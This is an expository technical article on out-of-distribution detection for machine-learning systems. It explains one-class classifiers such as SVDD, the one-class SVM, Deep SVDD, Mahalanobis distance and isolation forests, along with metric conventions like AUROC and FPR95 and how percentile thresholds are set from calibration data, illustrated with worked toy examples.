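# Out-of-distribution detection with one-class classifiers, percentile thresholds and severity grades

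## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. An in-distribution input, or normal input, comes from the same distribution as the training data, while an OOD input comes from a different one. A common tool for OOD detection is the one-class classifier, which learns only from normal examples and scores how far each new input departs from them.

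Moya and Hush coined the term "one-class classification" in 1996. Early users applied the idea to machines such as helicopter gearboxes and nuclear plants, for which there were few or no examples of catastrophic states. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how safety engineers now use out-of-distribution detectors to check whether an autonomous system is still inside its operational design domain, the range of conditions that its safety case covers. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors for systems such as self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones over cities.

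### Why a model answers confidently anyway

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes. For example, a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks, computes a score for each class. The softmax function then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 by dividing e^(score) for each class by the sum of e^(score) over all ten. The largest share is the network's confidence. Because there is no "none of these" class, the shares for a photograph of a house number are still divided among the ten classes.

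In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured the confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Its average confidence was 95% on ordinary test images, of which it misclassified about 9%, and 80% on photographs of house numbers, for which every possible answer was wrong.

They also proved a theorem about networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into finitely many regions, within which every class score is a straight-line function of the input. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on each score changes at a constant rate, so unless two classes have identical weights, one class's score exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit. With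 two classes, a margin of 1 gives a confidence of 73% and a margin of 5 gives 99.3%. The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded, so it does not by itself explain the result for the house numbers.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained to tell cats from dogs learns the features that separate the two. An airplane may have some of those features, and the network has had no reason to learn which features an airplane lacks.

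However, a network's confidence sometimes falls on unfamiliar inputs, as it should. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found across eight datasets that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. This fall in confidence is not reliable, and the exceptions can be serious. Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, collected 33 clinical tumour samples from outside the training data that a classifier already in clinical use had misclassified.

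### Why the detector rarely sees what it must catch

One way to detect OOD inputs is to collect examples of them and train the classifier with an extra "anything else" class. This works when the designer can guess what the OOD inputs will look like, but in many applications nobody can. Li and colleagues tested the approach on a small scale by training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

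Robotics has the same difficulty. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows a single trained robot failing to put a square on a peg in six different ways: the square slipped out early or late, landed at one of several tilts, or never left the table. Collecting a full set of such failures is slow and expensive, and a detector trained on some of them may miss the rest. But successful runs are already available because the robot learned from them.

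Li and colleagues found that the features which best separate normal from OOD images depend on the OOD images. When they kept only the most useful features for one OOD collection, detection improved on that collection and got worse on others. A designer who has only normal data therefore cannot choose features well, and has to use a generic measure of distance.

### From input to severity grade

A complete monitor works through six steps:

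1. An input arrives, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings.
2. The monitor reduces it to features, a list of numbers describing the input. These often come from an inner layer of a neural network.
3. The one-class classifier turns the features into an anomaly score, a single number that rises as the input looks less like the training data.
4. The monitor compares the score with a threshold. The designer sets the threshold beforehand, using a calibration set: normal examples kept out of training for this purpose.
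5. If the score is above the threshold, the monitor flags the input.
6. In some systems, a flagged input also receives a severity grade, a number or level stating how serious the departure is.

Suppose a monitor has a calibration set of 999 scored normal examples. The 99th percentile of their scores is 2.0, with 990 scores at or below it and nine above. To add some margin, the designer multiplies the percentile by a safety factor of 1.2, which sets the threshold at 2.4. A new input scores 3.6, which is 1.5 times the threshold, so the monitor flags it. Whether that ratio predicts how much trouble the input will cause is a separate question from whether to flag it.

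The robot monitor of Xu and colleagues produces a yes-or-no flag in much the same way, but it doesn't grade severity. A feature extractor processes the camera images, and a score network maps the resulting features and the robot's joint and gripper readings to one number. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs and vary it over the course of the task, because some moments of folding a towel are more variable than others.

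### False alarms, missed detections and AUROC

A monitor's false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags, and its missed detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it fails to flag. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but raises the missed detection rate. The share of flagged inputs that are actually OOD depends on both rates and on how rare OOD inputs are.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares scores without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

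In a toy example, three normal inputs score 1.0, 1.5 and 2.6, and three OOD inputs score 1.2, 3.0 and 3.6. The OOD input has the higher score in seven of the nine normal-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. With the threshold at 2.4, the monitor flags one of the three normal inputs and misses one of the three OOD inputs. Multiplying all six scores by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 2.4 then flags every input.

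A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still perform poorly. When Hein and colleagues used their network's confidence to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, the AUROC was 0.85, but a cut-off that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. A monitor with a high AUROC can also raise alarms too early. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), every monitor reached an AUROC of 1.00 on one suite of simulated tasks. But on that suite and a second one, 29 to 38% of one monitor's alarms came before the robot had begun to fail, compared with 7 to 21% for another monitor.

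### Two meanings of "positive"

Papers on detection usually report true and false positive rates, but they disagree about which inputs are the positives. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) and the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) treat normal inputs as positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepted as normal. Their widely quoted FPR95 is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. It is a missed detection rate, as defined above, because it measures the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs.

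*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark's successor, reverses this by treating OOD inputs as positive, which makes FPR95 a false alarm rate. Some robotics papers do the same. For example, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failed run as positive, so its false positive rate is the share of successful runs that trigger a warning.

| Reported figure | Normal inputs are positive | OOD inputs or failures are positive |
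|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 1 − false alarm rate | 1 − missed detection rate |
| False positive rate | Missed detection rate | False alarm rate |
| FPR95 | Missed detection rate when the false alarm rate is 5% | False alarm rate when the missed detection rate is 5% |
| AUROC | Same value | Same value |
| Example | *OpenOOD* | Zhang and colleagues |

Some papers are inconsistent about which class counts as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD inputs positive but measures the false positive rate at the point where 95% of normal data is correctly classified. Taken literally, that would make this rate 5% for every detector, so readers have to check the evaluation code to know which error was measured.

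### New classes, changed conditions and wrong answers

Inputs can be OOD for different reasons. One is a new class, also called semantic shift. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a dog crosses the road in front of a car whose vision model has no category for dogs, so the model cannot classify it correctly. Another is a change of conditions, or covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the correct labels stay the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, does not.

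Both are OOD under the definition at the start of this section. Zhang and colleagues instead count images with changed conditions as in-distribution, because a blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog. A monitor that flags this photo is therefore correct under the first definition but raises a false alarm under theirs.

OOD inputs also differ in how far they are from the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues class other photographs of objects as near OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far OOD. Near OOD inputs are much harder to detect. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector that, with CIFAR-10 as the training data, has an AUROC of 1.00 for handwritten digits and 0.92 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then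 tested it on dogs. A distance-based detector using the network's features reached an AUROC of 0.54, hardly better than guessing, because training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats.

Papers do not always agree on which collections are near OOD and which are far. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, Zhang and colleagues could not sort the OOD collections by meaning, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors performed on them. They put iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, in the far group. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as near. An average over "near OOD" in one paper may therefore not be comparable with the same average in another.

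The user of a monitor mostly wants to know something else again, which is whether the model's answer is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call an input out-of-model-scope when the monitored model gets it wrong, whether or not the input is OOD. The category depends on the model, since a different network makes different mistakes. (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the same phrase for inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which the model relies.)

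Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are not always the ones a model gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images by a factor of two, accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that flagged every brightened image would have rejected four correct predictions for each wrong one. Models also make mistakes on normal inputs, and an ideal OOD detector lets all of those mistakes through.

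To see how much that matters, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that flags every OOD input and no normal one, and counted how many of the model's errors it caught. In the 18 tests with new classes, the most favorable case for OOD detection, it missed more than 7% of the errors in the median test. It missed more in tests with changed conditions or deliberately manipulated images. The exact share depends on the mix of normal and OOD inputs in the test, but no improvement in OOD detection can bring it to zero.

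One-class classifiers are usually fitted to all of a network's training images, including those the network misclassifies. In one experiment by Guérin and colleagues, the network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. They removed such images before fitting a simple monitor, and the share of model errors it caught rose from 75% to 77% on average, while the share of its flags that were correct stayed at 68%. The gain is small, but removing the images takes almost no extra work.

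## How one-class classifiers score an input

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an input that is improbable under the distribution of normal data. If p(x) is the density of that distribution, the anomalies are the inputs with p(x) ≤ τ for some small cut-off τ. This definition is useful only if most normal data lie in a fairly small region, which anomaly detection methods generally assume.

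Nobody knows p(x) for photographs or robot sensors, so practical methods compute a substitute. Some draw a boundary around the training data, and others measure an input's distance from that data. An isolation forest counts how many random cuts it takes to separate an input from the rest. An autoencoder compresses the input and then approximately reconstructs it from the compressed version.

### The smallest sphere

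Suppose a monitor uses two features and has four normal training examples, at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The smallest circle containing all four has its centre at (0, 0) and a radius of 2. A new input at (3, 2) is √(3² + 2²) = √13, or about 3.6, from the centre. That distance is its anomaly score. It is more than 2, so the input is outside the circle.

Support vector data description (SVDD; Tax and Duin, 2004) fits a sphere in this way for any number of features. However, a sphere that must contain every training point is sensitive to outliers. Adding a fifth example at (10, 0), perhaps from a faulty sensor, moves the centre to (4, 0) and triples the radius to 6. The input at (3, 2) is then well inside the sphere, only 2.2 from the centre.

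SVDD therefore lets some training points stay outside, at a price. For n training points x₁ to xₙ, it chooses a centre c, a radius R and an allowance ξᵢ for each point, called its slack:

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here φ(x) is the position of x in the space that contains the sphere. In the toy example, this is just the pair of features. Points inside the sphere have zero slack. The designer chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller ν increases the penalty for leaving a point outside the sphere. The centre is a weighted average of the training points, and no point's weight can exceed 1/(νn). With 1,000 points and ν = 0.01, a single bad example can have a weight of at most one tenth.

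Slack is the amount by which an input's squared distance from the centre exceeds the squared radius. For the input at (3, 2) and the original circle, it would be 13 − 4 = 9, although the input is only 1.6 beyond the boundary. *One Class Classification for Anomaly Detection* (2011) criticises SVDD's slack variables for lacking a clear geometric meaning.

Real data rarely fill a ball, so Tax and Duin also use kernels, which let the boundary bend. A kernel k(a, b) measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of φ(a) and φ(b) in some other, often much larger, space. The common Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The score needs only kernel values, so the program never has to compute φ:

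s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖² = k(x, x) − 2 Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + a constant

where αᵢ is the weight of training point xᵢ in the centre. A sphere in the larger space can correspond to a curved boundary around the original data, or to several separate islands.

The designer still has to choose γ. If it is too large, the boundary closes separately around each training point, and if it is too small, the boundary hardly bends. It is hard to tell which has happened without anomalies to test on. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) used kernel SVDD as a comparison in *Deep One-Class Classification*. They chose γ using a tenth of the test data and acknowledged that this gave kernel SVDD a small advantage. They also noted that the amount of computation grows at least with the square of the number of training points.

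The Gaussian kernel also distinguishes poorly between inputs far from the data. Every k(x, xᵢ) is close to 0 for these inputs, so the score levels off at 1 plus the constant. An input a hundred kernel widths away scores practically the same as one a thousand widths away.

### The one-class support vector machine and ν

Schölkopf and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, use a flat boundary instead of a sphere. Their one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) looks for a plane that separates most of the training data from the origin, with as wide a gap as possible:

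minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The vector w sets the plane's orientation, and ρ/‖w‖ is the plane's distance from the origin. The score is s(x) = ρ − w·φ(x), with the sign chosen so that a higher score means a more anomalous input. The score is negative on the normal side of the plane, zero on the plane and positive on the other side.

With a Gaussian kernel, the two methods give the same boundary. Since k(x, x) = 1, every φ(x) lies on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and a plane or a smaller sphere can cut the same cap off its surface. At the extreme setting ν = 1, all training points have equal weight, and the methods rank inputs by their average similarity to the training data, which is a classical density estimate.

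In both methods, ν is an upper bound on the share of training points outside the boundary and a lower bound on the share outside or exactly on it. This is the ν-property, and for SVDD it follows from a short calculation. If the centre stays fixed and R² rises by a small amount δ, the first term of the objective rises by δ. The slack of each point outside the sphere falls by δ, which lowers the objective by δ/(νn) per point. Growing the sphere therefore lowers the objective only while more than νn points are outside.

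With 1,000 training points and ν = 0.01, the sphere leaves ten points outside. Its radius is then the eleventh-largest distance from the center to a training point, which is the 99th percentile of those distances. Choosing ν therefore sets a percentile threshold before training begins. Unlike a threshold set on held-out scores, this one is computed from the same points the sphere was fitted to, so new normal inputs may fall outside more often than ν suggests.

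The documentation page for *sklearn.svm.OneClassSVM* in version 0.13 of the Python library scikit-learn lists a default ν of 0.5. A designer who keeps this default allows up to half of the normal training data to count as anomalous, possibly without noticing.

### Deep SVDD and collapse

Kernel methods work on features that somebody has already chosen. Deep SVDD, the method that Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues introduced, trains a neural network to produce features that fit in a small sphere. In its simpler form it minimises

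(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖²

where φ is now the network, W stands for all its weights and Wˡ for those of layer l. The first term pulls the training examples towards the centre c, and the second keeps the weights small. The score of a new input is s(x) = ‖φ(x; W) − c‖², its squared distance from the centre after training. A second form of the method has a radius and a ν, and obeys the ν-property.

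No term in the loss rewards the network for keeping anomalies away from the centre. The first term reaches its minimum of zero if the network sends every possible input to c. All inputs then score 0, and no threshold can separate them. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and identify three ways in which it can happen:

- **A badly chosen centre.** A network without constant terms whose weights are all zero gives the same output, c₀, for every input. If c equals c₀, or if training can move c there, this useless network is optimal. The designer should therefore fix c before training, somewhere other than c₀. Ruff and colleagues use the average output of the initial network on some of the training data.
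- **Bias terms.** A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its result. If the layer's weights go to zero, only the constant remains, and later layers can turn it into c. The network should have no biases.
- **Bounded activation functions.** A sigmoid unit's output never exceeds 1. If one of its inputs is positive for all the training data, a very large weight pushes the output close to 1 every time, and the unit then acts as a bias. ReLU, which has no upper limit, avoids this.

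These rules prevent the known ways a network can learn a constant output, but the network can still discard the information that would reveal an anomaly. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as a deficiency of Deep SVDD, as well as its use of a rule of thumb, rather than the optimisation, to set the centre and radius.

The sphere can also be a poor fit to the mapped normal data. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows a Deep SVDD sphere with a large empty space inside. An anomaly mapped there gets a low score even though no normal example is near it, and shrinking the sphere would exclude many normal examples.

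Ruff and colleagues tested the method by treating one class of images as normal and the other nine as anomalies, then repeating this for each class. On handwritten digits, the average AUROC over the ten classes was 0.95 for Deep SVDD and 0.91 for kernel SVDD. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which are harder, both averaged 0.65, so learning the features together with the sphere brought no average gain. Deep SVDD did better on some classes, such as cats and dogs, and worse on others, such as frogs and deer. With birds as the normal class, it scored 0.51, about the same as guessing.

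### Distances to the training data

A plain distance treats all directions alike. In the toy example, the training points extend to 2 along the first feature but only to 1 along the second, yet an input at (0, 2) is just on the circle. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each direction relative to the spread of the data. For a feature vector z, it is

d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

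where μ is the mean of the training features and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. The four training points have a variance of 2 in the first feature, 0.5 in the second and no covariance. For the input at (3, 2), d² = 3²/2 + 2²/0.5 = 12.5, so the distance is 3.5. For (0, 2) it is √(2²/0.5), or 2.8, exactly twice the 1.4 of the training point at (2, 0).

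A nearest-neighbour detector scores an input by its distance to the k-th closest training point z₍ₖ₎, s(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, so it needs no centre. The table uses k = 1.

| New input | Distance to centre | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| (0, 2) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| (3, 2) | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Under the first two scores, (0, 0) is the most normal input possible, although no training example lies there. The nearest-neighbour detector gives (0, 0) and (0, 2) the same score.

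The circle's score also depends on the features' units. If the first feature changes from metres to centimetres, the training points at (±2, 0) move to (±200, 0) and the circle's radius becomes 200. The input at (0, 2) is now almost at the centre relative to the radius. Ruff and colleagues warn in their 2020 review that features with wide ranges can mask anomalies in this way. The input's Mahalanobis distance is still 2.8 because the covariance matrix accounts for the change in units.

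A monitor that uses nearest-neighbour scores has to store the training features and search them for each input. Normal examples from a rare and varied group score high because their neighbours are far away. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to one stray training example but makes small groups look more anomalous.

The Mahalanobis distance suits data that form a single bell-shaped cloud (a Gaussian distribution), for which d²/2 equals −log p(z) up to a constant. Image classifiers produce a separate cluster for each class, so Lee and colleagues proposed a variant in 2018 that computes one mean per class and a shared covariance matrix. The score is the smallest distance to any class mean. This variant uses the class labels of the normal data but needs no OOD examples.

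In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined why the variant works far better on some networks than on others. They tested it on NINCO, a collection of OOD images, using two networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector missed 31% of the NINCO images with one network and 58% with the other, which was the more accurate classifier.

The lengths of the feature vectors explain this. If the features formed Gaussian clouds with a shared covariance, their lengths would hardly vary, because in 1,024 dimensions the random variations nearly cancel out. In the network with the worse detection, the lengths varied a great deal, both between classes and within them. Inputs with short feature vectors got low scores whether or not they were normal. This helps explain why plain black or single-colour images are often mistaken for normal inputs, since they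 barely activate the network and so have short feature vectors.

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means and covariance. They found consistent improvements across 44 ImageNet networks.

### Random cuts and reconstruction

*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) presents an algorithm that aims to isolate anomalies directly instead of describing the normal data. The algorithm takes a random sample of the training data, picks a feature at random and cuts the sample in two at a random value of that feature. It keeps cutting the pieces until each point is alone or the tree of cuts reaches a depth limit, then repeats the process to build many trees. A point far from the others usually takes few cuts to isolate.

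The score converts the average number of cuts, E[h(x)], into a number between 0 and 1:

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(m)), with c(m) = 2H(m − 1) − 2(m − 1)/m

Here m is the sample size, H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, and c(m) is roughly the number of cuts needed to isolate an average point. If the depth limit leaves several points together, the algorithm adds an estimate of the cuts still needed to separate them. For the recommended sample of 256 points, c is about 10.2. An input isolated after an average of 4 cuts scores 0.76, and one isolated after an average of 12 cuts scores 0.44.

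It is unclear whether the method suits purely normal training data. According to Wikipedia's article *Isolation forest*, it performs well even if the training set contains no anomalies. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proves that it is effective at finding isolated points within a sample. But a monitor scores new inputs, which were not in the sample used to make the cuts. In the toy example, every cut on the first feature falls between −2 and 2, and every cut on the second falls between −1 and 1, so the inputs (3, 2) and (300, 200) fall on the same side of every cut and get the same score.

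An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input to a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The score is the squared reconstruction error, s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the rebuilt input. A network trained on normal data should learn to compress what normal inputs have in common, and so rebuild other inputs badly. Hawkins and colleagues used such a score in 2002.

The result depends on how much the autoencoder compresses its input. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with no compression can copy any input perfectly, while one that compresses every input to the same constant can only return the average training example. Between these extremes, an autoencoder can still reconstruct some anomalies perfectly. For the four toy points, the best linear autoencoder that compresses each input to one number keeps the first feature and replaces the second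 with 0. It turns (3, 2) into (3, 0), for an error of 4. But it reconstructs (300, 0) perfectly and gives it a score of 0, lower than the normal example (0, 1), which scores 1.

### Why the features matter as much as the classifier

All these scores can only reflect differences that the features capture. In an example from the 2020 review by Ruff and colleagues, a white cat may be closer in raw pixels to a dog than to other cats. A detector for new kinds of animal needs features such as whiskers and pupil shape, whereas a detector for carpet flaws needs fine texture.

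Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) added a one-class SVM to existing image classifiers in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*. The last layers of a classifier separate its classes, so normal images form many clusters there, with OOD images in between. Abdelzad and colleagues therefore looked for an earlier layer where normal images form one compact group.

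To choose a layer, they fitted a one-class SVM to the training images' features at each layer. Where a layer produced a grid of values for each channel, they averaged the absolute values over the grid to get one number per channel. They set ν to 0.001, so at most one training image in a thousand could lie outside the boundary. They measured how well each SVM separated normal test images from OOD images and kept the layer with the lowest error. For a 44-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, this was the thirteenth residual layer.

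The table gives the missed detection rates for that network at a 5% false alarm rate. ODIN refines softmax confidence by rescaling the class scores and slightly altering the input. The Mahalanobis detector used features from the end of the network.

| OOD images | Softmax confidence | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Early-layer SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (photographs of objects) | 36% | 20% | 68% | 8% |
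| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 28% | 9% | 64% | 2% |
| House numbers | 21% | 10% | 17% | 4% |
| Gaussian noise | 38% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The early layer helped less for another network, trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. For that network, the SVM missed 52% of TinyImageNet images and ODIN missed 51%.

The result is also weaker because Abdelzad and colleagues used TinyImageNet both to choose the layer and to test the detector, so the first row of the table is not a test on unseen OOD data. They found that the thirteenth layer was the best choice for each of four OOD collections. But early layers mostly respond to colours, edges and textures, and three of the four collections consisted of photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10's size. The agreement among the collections therefore doesn't show that a detector using this layer would recognise a new kind of animal as OOD if it were photographed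 in the same way as the training images.

Mahalanobis detectors originally used features from both early and late layers, but Müller and Hein report that by 2025 they used only the features just before the class scores. By then, many networks were also pretrained on very large image collections before training on the task at hand, so their late features covered much more than one short list of classes. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) was an early example of one-class detection with pretrained networks. Other work, covered in the 2025 survey on CLIP-like models, uses features from models trained on images together with text.

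Robot monitors from 2026 still use part of the early-layer idea. They read the inner layers of the model they monitor, as the one in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* does.

### Units, zero, tail and upper limit

Unlike AUROC, a threshold, a safety factor or a severity grade depends on the numbers themselves, and these mean different things for different methods.

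| Score | Units | Meaning of zero | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | Squared feature units | Input maps to the centre | None |
| One-class SVM, Gaussian kernel | None | Input is on the boundary | ρ |
| Mahalanobis distance | Standard deviations | Features equal the mean | None |
| k-th nearest neighbour | Feature units | k training points match the input | None, or 2 if all feature vectors have length 1 |
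| Isolation forest | None | Not reached in practice | 1 |
| Autoencoder error | Squared input units | Perfect reconstruction | None, unless inputs and outputs are bounded |

The ratio of a score to the threshold depends on how the score is defined, even when the monitor flags exactly the same inputs. In the monitor with a threshold of 2.4, a new input that scores 3.6 is at 1.5 times the threshold. With squared distances, the threshold would be 5.76 and the score 12.96, so the ratio would be 2.25. Moving the zero point also changes the ratio. The form of Deep SVDD with a radius can subtract that radius from the score, so that zero marks the boundary. Subtracting 2.0 from the original threshold and score gives 0.4 and 1.6, and the ratio becomes 4.

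The meaning of a score also depends on the number of features. If normal data follow a Gaussian distribution with two features, only about one normal input in 650 has a Mahalanobis distance above 3.6. With 1,024 features, a normal input typically has a distance of about 32, and practically all normal inputs have distances above 3.6. An input with a distance near zero would be extremely unusual, but it would get the lowest score.

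Even the figure of one in 650 depends on the tail of the score distribution, meaning how quickly high scores become rare among normal inputs. In several networks, Müller and Hein found much heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution predicts, so a threshold calculated from a Gaussian would raise more false alarms than intended. Designers avoid this by setting the threshold at a percentile of held-out normal scores.

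An upper limit on scores restricts how serious a departure can appear. Isolation forest scores cannot exceed 1, so with a threshold of 0.7, no input can score 1.5 times the threshold (1.05), however strange it is.

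## Setting the threshold at a percentile of normal scores

A percentile threshold needs only normal data. The designer chooses α, the share of normal inputs that the monitor may flag, and then takes five steps:

1. Set aside n normal examples as a calibration set, and train the classifier on the rest.
2. Score the calibration examples with the finished classifier.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
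4. Compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
5. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and flag any new input that scores higher.

In the running example, n = 999 and α = 0.01, so k = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. The 990th lowest score is 2.0. Without a safety factor, the monitor flags every input that scores above 2.0.

If α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), then k is larger than n and no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold. A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 calibration examples.

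The "+ 1" in step 4 matters when the calibration set is small. By default, the Python library NumPy instead interpolates between sorted scores, which puts the 99th percentile of 99 scores just above the 98th lowest. On average, about 2% of new normal inputs score higher than that, twice the 1% target, compared with 1.1% when there are 999 scores.

### Why training scores set the threshold too low

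A classifier fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so skipping step 1 and taking the percentile from the training scores sets the threshold too low. The extreme case is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1. Each training example is its own nearest neighbour and scores 0, so the threshold is 0 and the monitor flags practically every new input.

The Mahalanobis distance has a milder form of the problem. Suppose a designer estimates the mean and covariance of 1,000 Gaussian features from 2,000 examples. The average squared distance is about 1,000 for those examples and about 2,000 for new normal ones, because the estimated covariance partly fits random variation in the training set. With ten features, the two averages differ by only about 1%.

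Experiments show a similar dependence on the number of features. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) describes a detector that models normal data as a mixture of Gaussians and sets thresholds using a curve fitted to the highest training scores. With a 1% target, the false alarm rate on held-out data was between 0.96% and 1.14% on four datasets with few features. It exceeded the target on the two datasets with the most features, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of estimating densities in many dimensions.

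### The average false alarm rate

The guarantee for held-out scores assumes that the calibration examples and the new normal input are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition.

Suppose the scores are also continuous, so that no two are equal. Then the new input's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when sorted with the 999 calibration scores. The monitor flags the input only if its score is in the top ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,000, or 1%. In general the chance is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is never more than α. Ties can only lower this chance, since the monitor does not flag a score equal to the threshold.

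This argument holds whatever the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the classifier. A classifier that gave every input a random score would also have a 1% false alarm rate, but it would miss 99% of OOD inputs.

### How much one calibration set can differ from the average

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. Any one set may contain unusually low or high scores, and the monitor uses the resulting threshold for as long as it runs.

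For each of the 999 calibration scores, some share of all normal inputs would score higher. These shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The threshold is the tenth-highest score, so the monitor's false alarm rate is the tenth-lowest share. The rate therefore varies according to a Beta(10, 990) distribution, whose mean is 1%.

The same calculation works for other sizes of calibration set. The table shows the results for a target of 1%.

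| Calibration examples | Rank of the threshold | False alarm rate in the middle 95% of calibration sets | Calibration sets with a rate above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 0.03% to 3.7% | 37% |
| 299 | 297 | 0.2% to 2.4% | 42% |
| 999 | 990 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 46% |
| 9,999 | 9,900 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 49% |

A larger calibration set keeps the false-alarm rate closer to 1%, but the rate is still above 1% nearly half the time. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the general rule that the rate's relative spread is proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration examples and α is the target rate. A 0.1% target therefore needs about ten times as many calibration examples as a 1% target for the same relative precision.

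### How many examples a firmer guarantee needs

A designer may want to be 95% sure that the monitor's own false alarm rate is at most 1%. The highest calibration score is the safest one to use as the threshold. The false alarm rate is then above 1% only if all n calibration scores fall in the lowest 99% of the distribution of normal scores, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ. This is 5.004% for n = 298 and 4.95% for n = 299, so the designer needs at least 299 calibration examples.

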